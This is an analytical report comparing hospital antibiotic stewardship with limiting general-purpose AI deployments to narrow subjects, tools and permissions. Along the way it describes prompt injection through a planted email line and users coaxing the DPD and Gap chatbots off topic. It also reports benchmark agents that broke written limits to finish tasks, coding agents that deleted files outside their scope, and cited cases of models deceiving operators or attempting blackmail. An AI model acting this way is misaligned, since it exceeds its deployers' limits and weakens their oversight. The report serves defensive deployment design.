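# Should general-purpose AI models be deployed in narrow configurations? The evidence from hospital antibiotic stewardship

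## Antibiotic stewardship and general-purpose AI models

Antibiotic stewardship is the work hospitals do to guide prescribers towards the right drug, dose and duration, and away from broad antibiotics that a patient does not need. Organisations that install a general-purpose AI model, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, face a similar choice, because the model can do many kinds of task and each use needs only a few. Should they limit each use to the subjects, tools, data and permissions it needs, as hospitals try to keep their broadest antibiotics for the patients who need them? And how much of what hospitals have learned by measuring the results of stewardship, including its failures, applies to AI?

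### Spectrum and empiric therapy

An antibiotic's spectrum is the range of bacteria it can kill or stop from growing. Amoxicillin, a common penicillin, has a fairly narrow spectrum. Extended-spectrum antibiotics, such as the hospital drug piperacillin/tazobactam, are active against many kinds of bacteria, including resistant ones, and stewardship tries to reserve them. The labels are relative. Baghdadi, Goodman and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical, contextual and hospital-level factors associated with escalation and de-escalation*, class ceftriaxone as broad, one step below piperacillin/tazobactam. Ceftriaxone is still narrower than meropenem.

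Health authorities use these differences to classify antibiotics. *UK Access, Watch, Reserve, and Other classification for antibiotics* (Bou-Antoun, Oettle and colleagues, 2025) sorts the antibiotics in routine British use by their spectrum and by how readily their use breeds resistance. Amoxicillin is in the Access group, the first or second choice for common infections. Ceftriaxone and piperacillin/tazobactam are in the Watch group, and meropenem is in Reserve, the group of last resort. The UK's current national plan aims for 70% of all human antibiotic use to come from Access. A panel of experts agreed the groups by consensus. The latest revision moved first-generation cephalosporins, an older family of drugs, from Watch to Access, partly because they suit patients with a mild or unconfirmed penicillin allergy.

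A doctor usually has to pick from such a list before anyone knows which bacterium is causing the infection. Laboratory results take 24 to 72 hours, according to *General Principles of Antimicrobial Therapy* (Leekha, Terrell and Edson, 2011). Until then, the doctor gives empiric therapy, an informed guess based on the symptoms, the site of the infection, the patient's history and the resistance patterns of local bacteria. For an otherwise healthy young adult who comes to an emergency department with suspected bacterial meningitis, two species are the most likely causes, and the recommended initial treatment is ceftriaxone plus a second antibiotic, vancomycin. Once the laboratory has identified the bacterium, the doctor should narrow the treatment to fit it, which clinicians call de-escalation.

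Doctors tend to choose broad drugs when they have to guess, because the two possible mistakes have such different consequences. If the drug misses the bacterium, a patient in septic shock may die before the laboratory identifies it. If the drug covers more than it had to, the patient will probably recover anyway, and much of the harm comes later or to someone else. Matuszak, Kolodziej and colleagues (2025) note in *Antibiotic De-Escalation in the Intensive Care Unit* that observational studies of septic shock have consistently found more deaths where the right antibiotic came late. They also cite a study of nearly 900,000 adults who arrived at US hospitals with sepsis. About 65% received drugs aimed at resistant staphylococci or at *Pseudomonas*, a bacterium that many common antibiotics do not work against, and in 90.5% of those patients no resistant organism turned up. Those prescriptions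 were not necessarily mistakes, because the doctors had no sure way of telling in advance which patients had resistant organisms.

Doctors often start with broad-spectrum antibiotics for infections well beyond sepsis. Baghdadi and colleagues followed 2.75 million adults in 920 US hospitals who began empiric treatment in 2019 against Gram-negative bacteria, a large group whose outer membrane keeps many drugs out. Of these patients, 54.5% started on an extended-spectrum regimen and 7.4% on a narrow one. Within five days, doctors had narrowed, reduced or stopped treatment for 49.2% and stepped it up for 6.5%. Most of the hospitals supplied no laboratory results, so the study can't establish how often starting broad was justified.

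Starting with a broad-spectrum antibiotic can be unsafe even for the patient being treated. Some infections of the heart valves develop over days or weeks, and for these Leekha and colleagues advise doctors to take several blood samples before giving antibiotics, because an early dose can suppress the bacteria and prevent doctors from identifying them. In urgent cases, though, protecting the patient does conflict with limiting resistance. *Modelling the implementation of narrow versus broader spectrum antibiotics* simulated *E. coli* bloodstream infections and found that a narrower first treatment lowered resistance to the second-line drugs over five years, but raised deaths and resistance to the first-line drug.

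### How one patient's treatment harms another

An antibiotic kills susceptible bacteria and leaves the others alive to multiply. According to *About Antimicrobial Resistance*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the survivors carry resistance traits in their DNA and can pass them to other bacteria, including bacteria that have never been exposed to the drug. Some *Klebsiella* bacteria, for example, make an enzyme that breaks down meropenem and most of its chemical relatives. A broad-spectrum drug selects for resistance in more species at once, many of them harmless gut bacteria, and heavy use increases resistance to the drugs that doctors need when the usual ones fail.

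Resistant bacteria then spread from person to person, both in hospital and outside it. So does *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that can cause deadly diarrhoea and that thrives when antibiotics have killed competing bacteria. An antibiotic can therefore harm patients who never took it, as CDC's *The Core Elements of Hospital Antibiotic Stewardship Programs* (2019) points out. Matuszak and colleagues put the worldwide toll for 2021 at 1.14 million deaths directly due to resistance and 4.71 million in which it played some part.

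Antibiotics also carry risks for the person who takes them. About one in five hospital patients on antibiotics has a serious adverse effect, according to the CDC, and about 30% of the antibiotics that US acute care hospitals prescribe are unnecessary or a poor choice. Patients given those antibiotics risk side effects for little or no benefit. The case for narrower prescribing therefore rests on protecting both the patient being treated and everyone else, though the risk to everyone else is harder to keep in mind when treating a patient.

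### Restriction and enablement

Paiva, Mergulhão and Salluh (2020) trace the word "stewardship" in this field to a 1996 paper by the physicians John McGowan and Dale Gerding in *What every intensivist must know about antimicrobial stewardship*. Stewardship programmes are now routine, and by 2018, 85% of US acute care hospitals reported having one with all seven of the elements that CDC recommends, including a named leader, a pharmacist and a system for tracking use. The programmes try to improve treatment, spare patients side effects and slow resistance, but these aims can conflict. Olivia Kates observes in the introduction to AMA Journal of Ethics' *Antimicrobial Stewardship* (2024) that nobody can maximise the benefit of treatment and minimise resistance at the same time without first agreeing how much each is worth.

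The methods fall into two groups, restriction and enablement. *Improving how physicians working in hospital settings prescribe antibiotics*, a systematic review published by Cochrane, defines restriction as "using rules to reduce the opportunity to engage in the target behaviour". Such a rule removes an option or sets a condition on its use. The review defines enablement as "increasing means/reducing barriers to increase capability or opportunity", which means help that makes the preferred choice easier but leaves the prescriber free to choose otherwise.

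The standard example of restriction is prior approval, in which the hospital names certain drugs that the pharmacy supplies only after a specialist agrees. In an illustrative case from the AMA Journal of Ethics issue, a hospital doctor admits an 89-year-old patient with delirium, suspects sepsis from a urinary infection, and orders meropenem until the cultures come back. The pharmacist reviewing the order finds an unremarkable urine test, no raised white-cell count and no risk factor for resistant bacteria, and suggests a narrower antibiotic. The doctor refuses because a bad outcome would be the doctor's responsibility. Under the hospital's protocol, the disagreement goes to the physician who directs the stewardship programme. The director sides with the pharmacist, and the doctor agrees to ceftriaxone but complains about "antibiotic police".

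Under audit and feedback, the usual example of enablement, the patient would have received meropenem straight away. A day or two later, a member of the stewardship team would have reviewed the chart and advised a change, which the treating doctor could have accepted or rejected. Prior approval affects the first dose, when uncertainty is greatest and a delay can be dangerous, so CDC tells hospitals that use it to have staff available to answer quickly and to watch for late treatment. Audit and feedback happens later, when more information is available, but by then the patient has already had some of the broad-spectrum drug.

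### Models, agents and the people who set them up

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many kinds of task. Its developer trains it on very large collections of text, computer code and often images, then trains it further to follow instructions and decline certain requests. Its skills are not separate components that a buyer can order one by one. A model that drafts a letter of complaint can also translate a contract, find the fault in a program and explain how a nerve toxin works. Unlike a spam filter, which is narrow from the start, a general-purpose model is broad by default, so an organisation that wants less breadth has to reduce it.

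On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when other software runs it in a loop, with each step depending on the result of the last. Suppose a furniture retailer uses a model to handle late deliveries. The retailer's software sends the model a customer's message and a list of tools, which are functions the software can run at the model's request, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund. The model outputs a request to look up a particular order number. The software runs the lookup and adds the result to the model's input, and the model produces its next request, perhaps for a refund. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or the software stops it.

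Permissions determine what each tool can do. The lookup tool might read one customer's orders or the whole customer database, and the refund tool might have a £50 limit or no limit. Because the software carries out every action, the model can't exceed these permissions, whatever it writes, unless the software has a flaw or another tool gives it the same access.

Three parties are involved in the set-up. The developer, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, decides what the model learns, what it declines to do and which safeguards run alongside it. The deployer, here the retailer, puts the model to a particular use. It writes the standing instructions, picks the tools, connects the data and sets the permissions. The user types the requests and may also connect personal accounts or approve individual actions. One party can hold more than one role. A developer that runs its own chat service is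 also a deployer. Someone who downloads a model with published weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and runs it at home is both deployer and user, and no company can switch anything off.

A deployer is somewhat like a doctor choosing an antibiotic before the culture results are back. It cannot know everything its users will ask for, and leaving every ability switched on avoids the embarrassment of refusing them. But unlike an antibiotic, which becomes less effective with use, a model does not get worse at chemistry because a customer asked it a chemistry question. If broad deployment harms other people, it must do so in some way other than through resistance.

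### Misuse and accident

One such route is misuse, in which a person deliberately causes harm with the model's help. Examples include a fraudster who has a model write convincing letters from a bank and someone who seeks its help to break into a company's network. In medicine, by contrast, "misuse" of antibiotics mostly means poor prescribing in good faith, as when a doctor orders meropenem just in case.

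An accident is harm that no user intended. The model may make an error, such as refunding the wrong customer, or take a step that nobody wanted, such as deleting records that stand in the way of finishing a task. It can also be misled by text, as in a prompt injection, where an outsider hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a line in an email telling it to forward the customer list. Although the outsider means harm, this counts as an accident because the user's own agent does the damage without the user intending it.

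The two call for different precautions. Limiting the subjects a model will discuss may hinder someone who wants instructions for an attack, but it does little to prevent a customer's refund from going astray. A £50 ceiling on refunds caps the loss from an error, an unwanted action or a planted instruction. It also caps what a dishonest customer can persuade the agent to pay on a single claim, but it does not restrict a user who only wants information.

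## What a narrow configuration is

A narrow configuration is a deployment that limits a general-purpose model to the subjects, tools, data and permissions that one use needs. A broad configuration leaves most of the model's abilities and tools available whatever the use. Both terms describe the deployment, so the same model can run a retailer's delivery desk, with access to one customer's orders and little else, and a chat service where people ask about anything.

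To apply the definition, a deployer first has to describe the job in some detail, because "helping customers" would justify almost any tool. The deployer then has to check, for everything the model can reach, whether the job would fail without it. An agent that handles late deliveries needs the order lookup but not the customer's payment history. Narrowness is relative, as it is with antibiotics. An agent that can read all of one customer's orders is narrower than one that can read every customer's orders, and broader than one that can read only the late order.

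### Five kinds of limit

Suppose the furniture retailer wants its model to deal only with deliveries. It could say so in the model's standing instructions. It could add a classifier, a separate AI system that catches questions on other subjects before the model answers them. It could withhold tools, data and permissions, as it does with a £50 ceiling on refunds, or restrict an ability to certain people, so that only staff can issue large refunds. It could also train the model further to remove unwanted abilities, or use a small specialised model that never had them.

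| Kind of limit | What enforces it | What stays possible if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions that set a scope | The model's trained tendency to follow the deployer's text | Anything the model will do in other deployments, using every tool connected to it |
| Classifiers that block or reroute subjects | A separate AI system that checks requests or answers | An answer on the blocked subject, unless the model itself declines |
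| Limits on tools, data and permissions | Software outside the model | Whatever the exposed tool or account allows |
| Limits on who may use an ability | Identity checks and account settings | Everything an approved user can do, done by someone else |
| Removal of an ability, or a small specialised model | The trained model itself | Whatever remains of the ability, or whatever someone restores by retraining |

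Deployers can combine these limits, and the failure of one matters less when another is still in place. If a customer persuades the retailer's model to ignore its instructions, the cap on refunds still applies.

Classifiers can keep a model to the deployer's chosen subject as well as block dangerous subjects. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024), a survey, describes an NVIDIA toolkit with "topical" guardrails to keep a conversation on its subject and separate guardrails against harmful content and unsafe code. The off-topic detector in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024) takes both the deployer's instructions and the user's question as input, because a question about mortgage rates is on topic for a bank but not for a furniture shop.

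Only removing an ability changes the model itself. Under any of the other limits, the model on the delivery desk still has the knowledge to explain how a nerve toxin works, and the deployer has only made that explanation harder to get. An antibiotic's spectrum, by contrast, is a property of the molecule, and no doctor's instruction can make amoxicillin work against *Pseudomonas*. Most narrow configurations are therefore more like a hospital's rules about meropenem, which restrict a broad drug that the pharmacy still stocks, than a prescription for amoxicillin. A small specialised model comes closest to a narrow drug, although strictly speaking it is a substitute for a general-purpose model, not a configuration of one.

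### Refusal training and monitoring

The training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests applies in every deployment, whatever the deployer wants the model for. A retailer also has good reason to turn away some harmless requests, such as a schoolchild's physics homework. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that models which refused toxic requests would still answer irrelevant ones, so shopping bots were giving out coding advice. It called confining a model to its purpose "scoping". *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) likewise distinguishes generic safety, which concerns harm to people, from "operational safety", a model's ability to accept the questions that belong to its job and refuse the rest.

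Monitoring an agent by logging everything it does and having someone read the logs afterward does not limit what the agent can do. This review may catch mistakes and prevent later ones, much as audit and feedback does in a hospital. But if the monitoring software can hold an action until somebody approves it, it works like prior approval and counts as a limit on permissions.

### How written instructions set a scope

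The easiest way to narrow a model is to describe its job in a system prompt, a block of text that the deployer's software places ahead of the conversation each time it calls the model. Lei and colleagues wrote system prompts for 21 single-purpose assistants, including a bank helper and a medical scheduler. Each prompt stated the assistant's role, listed what it should and shouldn't handle, gave rules for resisting manipulation, and included some examples and a stock reply for questions outside the scope.

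Developers train models to follow the system prompt over the user's instructions when the two conflict. But the model receives both as text, and only its training makes it prioritise the system prompt.

The parcel company DPD's chatbot failed publicly in January 2024. Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, couldn't get it to put him through to a person, so he asked it for a joke and then for a poem about its failings. It wrote both, and called DPD "the worst delivery firm in the world". *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reports that it also swore at his request, after stating that it wasn't allowed to. DPD blamed an error after a system update and switched off the AI component. The company didn't publish the chatbot's instructions, so the only evidence of a ban on swearing is the chatbot's own output. The harm was embarrassment,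 because the chatbot only produced text.

Similar failures have happened since. According to The Information's *Corporate Chatbots Gone Wild*, a user got the clothing retailer Gap's chatbot to answer questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany. Sierra, which supplied the chatbot, apologised. According to EMARKETER's *Gap's AI chatbot slip-up spotlights rising brand safety concerns*, Sierra said its abuse detection had stopped attempts on its other clients' bots but missed this one because someone had "inadvertently misconfigured" the guardrails. At Glean, an AI search company, a reporter simply asked the chatbot how much vodka to buy for a party of about 20, and it recommended two to three bottles.

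### How well models keep to a subject

Anecdotes like these can't show how often instructions fail. Early measurements on small models were discouraging. Yunis and colleagues told Mistral-7B, whose weights are published, to handle only certain kinds of task and answer everything else with a fixed refusal. It refused between 28% and 70% of out-of-scope requests, depending on the scope and the type of request, and wrongly refused 10% to 16% of in-scope requests. Further training on examples of what to refuse generally worked better.

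Lei and colleagues tested larger models too. They gathered 3,351 exam questions that had nothing to do with the 21 assistants' jobs, and put them to each assistant in two forms, plain and disguised. To disguise a question, another model rewrote it to look like the assistant's ordinary business while keeping its content, roughly as if a patient booking an appointment also needed an algebra problem solved. The results for English questions varied widely:

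| Model | In-scope questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

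A model can score well in either refusal column by refusing too much, as GPT-4o mini did. The study therefore combines the columns into one score, 2AR/(A + R), where A is the share of in-scope questions accepted and R is the average of the two refusal rates. This is the harmonic mean of A and R, so a low value of either pulls the score down sharply, and a bot that refused everything would score zero. GPT-5 scored 89.0% and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 97.5%.

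In the same study, adding a line after each user message that directed the model back to its system prompt raised Llama-3.3's refusal rate for disguised questions from 4% to 85%, and the model still accepted 98% of legitimate ones. But the same line made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refuse 43% of legitimate questions. Answering one disguised question also made models more likely to answer others. After Phi-4, acting as a human resources assistant, had answered one, its refusal rate for others fell from 67% to 8%.

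Newer models keep to a subject well if nobody disguises the request. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested how 32 model configurations responded when a user asked, directly or by hinting, for something the system prompt forbade. When the prompt permitted only certain topics, the models complied with it 97.1% of the time on average. Across all the kinds of rule tested, average compliance was 78.3% when the prompt simply stated the rule and 93.2% when it also told the model to ignore attempts to override it.

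This is probably good enough for a business that mainly wants its chatbot to stick to the topic of deliveries. It is much less reassuring where a single answer could do serious damage, because someone who wants that answer will disguise the question and can try many times.

### How well models keep to limits on action

Instructions about tools were less reliable than instructions about topics. In McCauley and colleagues' tests, a ban on a particular tool held 89.5% of the time, but a ban on all tool calls held 53.2% of the time. A deployer who wants no tool calls would do much better to connect no tools.

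Models are most likely to break written limits when they can't finish the task otherwise. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 such tasks for agents that test the security of websites. In one, the agent had an ordinary helpdesk account and had to check whether that account could retrieve a code from a restricted ticket. It was instructed to avoid changing who owned a ticket, but it could read the code only by reassigning the ticket to itself, so any agent that returned the code had broken the rule. For the other runs, a separate AI model checked the record of the agent's actions for forbidden steps.

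Across eight models, the share of runs that stayed within bounds ranged from 34.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 86.7% for Trinity Large Thinking. Trinity may have done well partly because it was less capable, as it solved only 12.2% of the tasks even without limits. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most capable of the eight and still stayed within bounds in 70.0% of runs. Overall, formal rules of engagement were no more reliable than a casual message. These figures overstate the problem somewhat, since the AI judge wrongly flagged some runs that had stayed within bounds, and most real tasks can be finished without breaking the limits. Even so, a security firm could hardly rely on written instructions alone to restrain an agent in a client's network.

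### Subject, action and user

A deployment can be narrow in subject (what the model will write about), in action (what the software lets the model do, including which records it can open) or in user (who can use it). Narrowing one does not narrow the others. A council's public chatbot that answers only questions about parking permits and has no tools is narrow in subject and action but open to everyone. A hospital's AI research assistant that can discuss any branch of medicine, but only with six named scientists, is narrow in user and broad in subject.

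McCauley and colleagues found a gap between topic rules and tool bans, which is a reason to test subject and action separately. *Mind the GAP* (2026), which set up agents in six fields including finance and law, likewise concludes that safe behaviour in text does not carry over to tool calls. A model's refusal in chat is therefore weak evidence about what it will do with a database.

### Hard cases

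Many coding agents have instructions to work on one repository (the folder that holds a project's code and its history) but also have a full command line, which can run almost any program on the machine. The agent may therefore be able to delete files elsewhere, use saved passwords or contact other computers. This configuration is narrow in subject but broad in the actions it allows. To narrow the actions too, the deployer could keep the full command line but run it in a sealed environment that contains little besides the repository and has no saved passwords or network connection.

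Written scope still helps such an agent, particularly when the user's request is vague. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents on 128 maintenance tasks, such as clearing out old files or restarting services. One request asked an agent to delete stale experiment files without saying whose, and the agent proposed deleting another person's. With the original requests, Claude Code made out-of-scope changes in 13 of the 128 tasks, Qwen Code in 24 and Codex in 54, and the automatic checkers meant to catch such actions approved most of them. After the researchers added a sentence stating whose files and which part of the system the agent could touch, none of the three made any out-of-scope changes.

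*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark with a similar result. Claude Code took no unrequested actions in runs that stated the authorised scope, but did so in 17.1% of runs after the researchers deleted that statement.

These results look much better than ScopeBench's, but the agents in Yang and colleagues' study could finish their work without exceeding their scope. The researchers also took each scope sentence from the benchmark's answer key, so it was complete and correct, which a busy programmer's instructions may not be. A written scope seems to work well when an agent would otherwise guess what to do, but it is less dependable when the agent has a reason to go further.

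A second hard case is a hospital tool that drafts discharge summaries, the letters that tell a patient's own doctor what happened in hospital. It writes one kind of document, cannot prescribe or send anything, and serves only ward staff. But if it can open every patient's record, it has far more data than the job needs and doesn't meet the definition. An error could put one patient's diagnosis into another's letter, and an instruction hidden in a scanned referral could make the model search records unrelated to the ward. The hospital can fix this without changing the model by having the software open only the record of the patient being discharged. Some summaries need a second record, as when a newborn's letter refers to the mother's infection, and the hospital would have to provide for those.

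The last case is a general chatbot from which the deployer has removed web access. The chatbot can no longer pick up hidden instructions from a web page or send data to one. But the configuration is still broad, because the chatbot will discuss any subject with any user, and the deployer hasn't specified a use, so there is no basis for judging what the chatbot needs.

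## The argument for narrow defaults and the case against it

Narrowing a deployment takes work, and it takes away things that some users would have found useful. The argument for doing it by default has six premises:

1. Most uses need only a small part of what a general-purpose model can do.
2. The part they do not need carries risk.
3. Deployers can make the limits hold.
4. People will comply with the limits.
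5. The harm will not simply move to another tool or supplier.
6. The work lost costs less than the harm avoided.

These are matters of degree, and modest shortfalls compound. Suppose, with invented figures, that limits hold 90% of the time, 80% of people comply, and a third of the harm that would otherwise have been prevented moves elsewhere. If these are independent, the deployer stops 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.67, or about 48%, of the harm it meant to prevent.

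### Objections to the premises

Most uses of a general-purpose model probably need only a few of its abilities. The retailer's delivery desk has no use for organic chemistry, and Brookings' *The myth of the monolith* lists companies that already sell models for single purposes, such as Amazon, which has a tool for writing clinical notes. But a deployer often can't tell in advance which abilities a job will need. A customer who wants a delivery moved may write in Portuguese or attach a hospital letter. The deployer could find out how often this happens by reviewing several months of logs, as long as the review covered rare requests as well as common ones.

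People disagree more about whether the unneeded part is dangerous. Marcus (2025), in *Stop Deploying General-Purpose AI Models For Everything*, cites studies in which general models deceived their operators or attempted blackmail. He argues that specialised systems, such as the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold, won't do this "because their operating parameters are much narrower". But an unused ability does no harm, and a system with only one job can still do it badly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a tool from the medical records company Epic that only predicted sepsis. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors a flood of false alerts. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Incident records could help resolve the disagreement if they included whether the harm came through something the job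 didn't need. An agent that refunds the wrong customer is using a tool it was supposed to have, so narrowing can only reduce the size of the mistake.

Deployers can enforce limits on tools and permissions much more reliably than bans on a subject, but subject bans matter most for preventing misuse. These bans are weakest once a developer publishes a model's weights. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, a chapter of an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, warns that users can probably remove any safety measure built into such a model. It calls for autonomous systems to come with a guarantee, meaning a figure for the probability of failure and a reason to believe it, as engineers provide in other safety-critical fields. The compliance rates in published benchmarks fall well short of that because they cover only a fixed set of test questions. Skilled testers with plenty of time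 and a reward for getting past the restrictions would provide better evidence.

Compliance depends partly on how long the approved route takes. The opinion article *Before ‘Shadow AI’ becomes the next Shadow IT* (Chief Healthcare Executive, 2026) imagines a junior doctor who suspects that patients are waiting longer for antibiotics since the hospital reorganised its triage. A formal request for the data would take weeks, so she exports a dataset and improvises with AI. Restricting AI tools might lead to more workarounds like this. A hospital might also prevent them by supplying a tool good enough to use, and Arnett reports that some US health systems have built their own secure chatbots. To find out, a hospital would have to measure unapproved use before and after the restriction, because a fall in approved use could mean either that staff had stopped using AI or that they had switched to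 unapproved tools.

Displacement is a serious problem for misuse, since a fraudster refused by one model can try another or download one. It is a much smaller problem for many accidents. If the retailer caps its refunds, no other company's agent starts overpaying the retailer's customers. Accidents can still be displaced if an employee finds the restricted agent too slow and switches to a less restricted one. Measuring the net effect would require counting harm across suppliers, which no single company can do from its own logs.

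The amount of work lost to narrow defaults is easy to underestimate because few people report it. Someone who gets a needless refusal usually gives up or does the job by hand. Keep The Future Human argues that "we may lose surprisingly little" by forgoing the most general and autonomous systems, but admits that medical progress would be slower. That judgement is about civilisation as a whole and doesn't help a retailer much. A retailer would learn more by randomly assigning similar work to a narrow and a broad configuration, then comparing the work completed and the harm done.

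### Bounded services, tools and minimal agency

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019) made a detailed case for bounded AI before chatbots were common. He was responding to researchers who pictured advanced AI as a single agent that improves itself and pursues goals in the world. He proposed a large collection of services instead, each with its own task, such as translation or spacecraft design. Existing services would help people develop new ones as needed, so the collection could do almost anything, although "no particular AI service will require all potential AI competencies".

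Developers could control such a system by limiting what information a component receives, resetting it to a saved state so that it doesn't accumulate information, and having one service criticise another's plans. Drexler did not think these controls removed the danger. He wrote that there is no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and that the services could help people with bad intentions.

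Drexler also thought that a bounded task can require very broad knowledge. A translation system works better if it knows a great deal about the world, and that knowledge doesn't give it any further task. This is a reason to limit what a model can do rather than try to remove what it knows. It also makes the proposal easier to apply today, since the industry mostly trains a few very general models and adapts them. Drexler extended his account to large language models in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. A narrow configuration is roughly one of his services with a general-purpose model doing the work.

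*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways to make an agent less dangerous. A developer can confine the agent's knowledge to one field, reduce its range of actions, stop it planning far ahead, or have another AI check its proposed actions. The paper's main proposal is a "Scientist AI", trained to explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. One use would be to estimate the chance that another agent's next action will cause harm, and to block the action if that chance is too high. The system would cover a very wide range of subjects but take very few kinds of action. The Scientist AI is a research plan, so there is no record of how it performs in use.

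Yoshua Bengio, the paper's lead author, had made a simpler argument to a Canadian parliamentary committee in 2024. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he said that most applications in business, science and medicine call for a system specialised in one kind of question, and that general models become "much more innocuous" once specialised.

Keep The Future Human sorts AI systems by autonomy, generality and intelligence. It treats systems that are strong in only one of these properties as the least worrying, and systems that combine two as useful but in need of careful management. It proposes banning systems that combine all three at a high level. It calls everything else "Tool AI", a category that includes many products this report counts as broad configurations.

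Computer security specialists make a similar recommendation for more ordinary reasons. Under the principle of least privilege, a program or person gets only the permissions its task needs, so that a mistake or a stolen password does less damage. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of common software risks, includes "excessive agency" in its list for language-model applications. It advises developers to remove tools, permissions and autonomy that the application doesn't need. One can accept this advice without believing that AI might escape human control, and the retailer's refund cap would make sense even if models never became more capable.

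### The pressure towards agents and broad access

The best-known argument against narrow defaults comes from the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people won't stick with tools, because agents will be more profitable and more intelligent. Gwern doesn't claim that broad agents are safe.

The economic half of the argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process speeds up when only part of it gets faster. If human review takes a share *h* of the total time, and AI makes the rest *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of 1/(*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*). Gwern's example is a trading system in which a person accounts for half the delay. If the software becomes ten times faster, the whole system becomes only 1.8 times faster, and no improvement in the software can make it more than twice as fast. The better the AI gets, the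 more a company gains by removing the person. Human reviewers who remain may not provide much protection either, since people check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it.

The other half of the argument concerns learning. A medical trial that can stop as soon as the answer is clear often needs far fewer patients than one with a fixed size. Gwern argues that an AI gains in a similar way when it can choose what to look at next and how long to work on it. He adds a short proof that an agent can always match a tool, because it can do whatever the tool does and take no other action. He thinks regulation and fear of disaster may slow the shift from tools to agents, but the pressure to make it will always be there. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superintelligence, also says that companies are making their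 models more agentic because customers want it.

The market has largely moved in the direction Gwern predicted. His argument is much weaker against narrow configurations, because a narrowly configured model can still be an agent. The retailer's agent gains a lot from being able to issue refunds without waiting for approval but nothing from being able to read the payroll, so competition pushes the retailer to grant only the first permission. The proof that agents can match tools also assumes, as Gwern says, that the agent has learned when not to act. The agents in ScopeBench that broke their written limits to finish a task had not learned this well enough.

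Developers who favour broad access argue that they can't foresee all the good uses people will find for a model. They also argue that wide release exposes faults while the stakes are still fairly low, an approach OpenAI calls iterative deployment. This second argument has some mathematical support. Drexler points out that if many copies of a system share what they learn, the time needed to gather a given amount of experience falls in proportion to the number of copies. If the developer promptly fixes each new error, it affects few copies. But this works at least as well for 100,000 copies confined to delivery desks as for 100,000 general chatbots. Developers do still need to give some people broad access, because narrow deployments can't reveal uses or dangers that nobody had thought of.

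The argument about defenders is harder to answer. A security engineer looking for a flaw in a hospital's network asks many of the same questions as a criminal looking for it. A subject ban blocks both, and the criminal may have an unrestricted model to use instead. This is a good objection to banning the subject for everyone. It is weaker against a default that a hospital's security team can get lifted, and it doesn't apply to stopping the delivery desk's model from answering network security questions.

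### Algorithmic stewardship

Eaneff, Obermeyer and Butte (2020) had already made the comparison with antibiotics in *The Case for Algorithmic Stewardship for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technologies*. They proposed that health systems set up programmes like antibiotic stewardship committees to oversee their AI and make sure hospitals use it safely, effectively and fairly, and for the benefit of diverse patients. The Journal of the American Medical Association published the proposal and, the following February, a letter about it, *Algorithmic Stewardship in Health Care* (Li and Wang, 2021).

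Later writers used the term "algorithmic stewardship" more broadly. In *Algor-ethics*, a paper on critical care, stewardship covers a system's whole life, from training and validation to continuing evaluation, and each hospital adapts it to its own data and equipment. Others recommend similar work without using the term. *A Clinical-Operational Framework for Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use in Infection Risk Management* recommends that hospitals keep an inventory of every AI tool they use to manage infections in patients with weakened immune systems. Each entry would list the tool's purpose, target population, risk level and known limitations, and the conditions for suspending it.

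National guidance in the United States is similar. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI advise hospitals to test tools on local data and keep monitoring them. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) also lists regular bias audits and role-specific staff training. According to OR Manager (2025), legal scholars writing in the same journal warned that this may be "aspirational" for many hospitals, because a small community hospital can't validate tools the way a large academic centre can.

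These proposals mainly borrow the committee from antibiotic stewardship. They call for checks on whether a tool works, whether it is fair and who is accountable for it. A general-purpose chatbot could pass these checks and still have access to far more than its job requires. The inventory comes closest to narrow configuration, because a deployer that has written down a tool's purpose can check whether the tool's permissions fit that purpose.

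### Matching the hospital to the deployment

To use hospital evidence on the question of breadth, one has to decide what corresponds to what.

| In the hospital | In an AI deployment | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | The configured model, with its tools and permissions | Loosely. A deployer can change a configuration, but a drug's spectrum is fixed |
| Infection | The job to be done | Well. Someone has to choose before knowing exactly what the case needs |
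| Prescriber | The deployer, and any user who grants access | Partly. A user may also be the victim or the attacker |
| Steward | The team that approves access and reviews logs | Well, where an organisation has such a team |
| Laboratory result | Records of what the job has actually used | Loosely. Past use can't rule out a need that hasn't come up yet |

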